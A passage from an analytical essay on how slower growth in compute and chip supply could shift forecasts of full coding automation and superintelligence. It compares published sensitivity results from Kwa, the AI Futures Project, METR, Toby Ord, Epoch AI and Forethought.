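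The most uncertain part of the model is how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Kwa assumes that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Starting from 37.5% automation, the middle of his range for January 2026, reaching 99% would take between about 2,000 and 2 billion times more. These extremes differ by a factor of a million, or about five years of growth at the model's starting rates, though extreme values are unlikely in his distribution. By comparison, a year's lag in FLOP per dollar changes compute by a factor of 1.5 at most.

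The table lists the published results, with the estimate for late chips in the last row. The rows cover different milestones, so only the sizes of the shifts can be compared.

| Input changed | Source | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each time-horizon doubling gets easier than the last | METR, on the AI Futures Project's model | 2028 to 2049 |
| Exponential growth in the time horizon instead of faster than exponential | AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 to 2034 |
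| The same, with a four-month doubling time | AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 to 2030 |
| Smaller speed-up from partly automated research | AI Futures Project, against its AI 2027 model | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and researchers combined | AI Futures Project, against its AI 2027 model | about 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input | AI Futures Project, against its AI 2027 model | about 1 year later |
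| Ideas get harder to find at close to the fastest rate considered | METR | 2032 to 2034 |
| All new chips a year late | estimate above | 3 to 7 months later |

The forecast date depends most on the shape of the time-horizon trend. If AI will eventually outperform humans on coding tasks of any length, the trend has to rise faster than an exponential at some point, which is why Kokotajlo prefers such a curve. Kwa leaves the time horizon out of his model because he thinks it is too poorly defined to settle the question.

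The AI Futures Project's breakdown is the best published evidence on hardware, though it doesn't separate hardware from other factors. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about five years later than its AI 2027 model had, and lower projections for compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Kwa's sensitivity analysis found modest effects for most parameters, but it didn't vary the compute path, so it provides little evidence about hardware.

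Slower compute growth probably affects the late dates in a forecast more than the median. The AI Futures Project notes that its projected growth in compute and researchers slows over time, which spreads the later outcomes over more years. If progress falls slightly short of what a 2028 date requires, the delay may therefore be much longer than the shortfall suggests.

### Whether slower compute growth delays advanced AI

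The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. His argument is mainly about how much each additional unit of compute improves models. He estimates that developers can scale reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Running models for longer also improves their answers, but the compute required grows exponentially. He thinks scaling might become about half as important as it has been. He also expects benchmarks to understate the slowdown, since reinforcement learning works best on skills with checkable answers, which benchmarks tend to measure.

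*Slowdown After 2028* argues that once growth in training compute slows, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. This assumes either that compute is the only source of progress or that algorithmic progress slows by just as much.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. An ability that is too expensive to use widely one year may be cheap a year or two later. Epoch AI also considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, including the figure that it takes 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. These points weaken Ord's case on cost, but they don't show that the frontier will keep advancing at the same speed.

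A stronger argument for continued progress is that AI will do more of the research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put the chance that progress then accelerates further at about 60%. Even a doubling would exceed the 55% speed-up needed to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. But the estimate applies only once AI can do all of the research, and spending could slow before then. Kwa's model includes partial automation and slower compute growth after 2029, and it still reaches 99% automation in 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

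Progress in algorithms may also depend on hardware, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If chips limit the number of experiments, even a large number of AI programmers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

The effect of hardware progress on AI timeline forecasts depends on how far labour can substitute for compute, and published estimates differ widely. Kwa assigns labour 12% to 35% of the combined returns to labour and compute, while Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 67% for OpenAI. If a developer's compute halves, keeping software research at the same speed takes 1.4 times as much labour with a labour share of 67%, almost 10 times as much with 23.5% (the middle of Kwa's range), and about 160 times as much with 12%. In Kwa's model, a tenfold rise in effective labour means going from 40% of research tasks automated to about 94%.

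Kwa finds that the labour share has little effect on his median date, because automation multiplies labour while compute keeps growing quickly. The share would matter more if compute stopped growing, a case his model doesn't cover.

Hardware could become more important after coding is automated, because labour would then be plentiful and chips scarce. The AI Futures Project finds that further gains in automated coding then matter progressively less, because the compute available for experiments limits progress. The remaining gains from automation come from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its December 2025 median case, better taste alone doesn't make progress accelerate, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. In some of the others, the rapid improvement slows down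 and superintelligence isn't reached until more compute is available.
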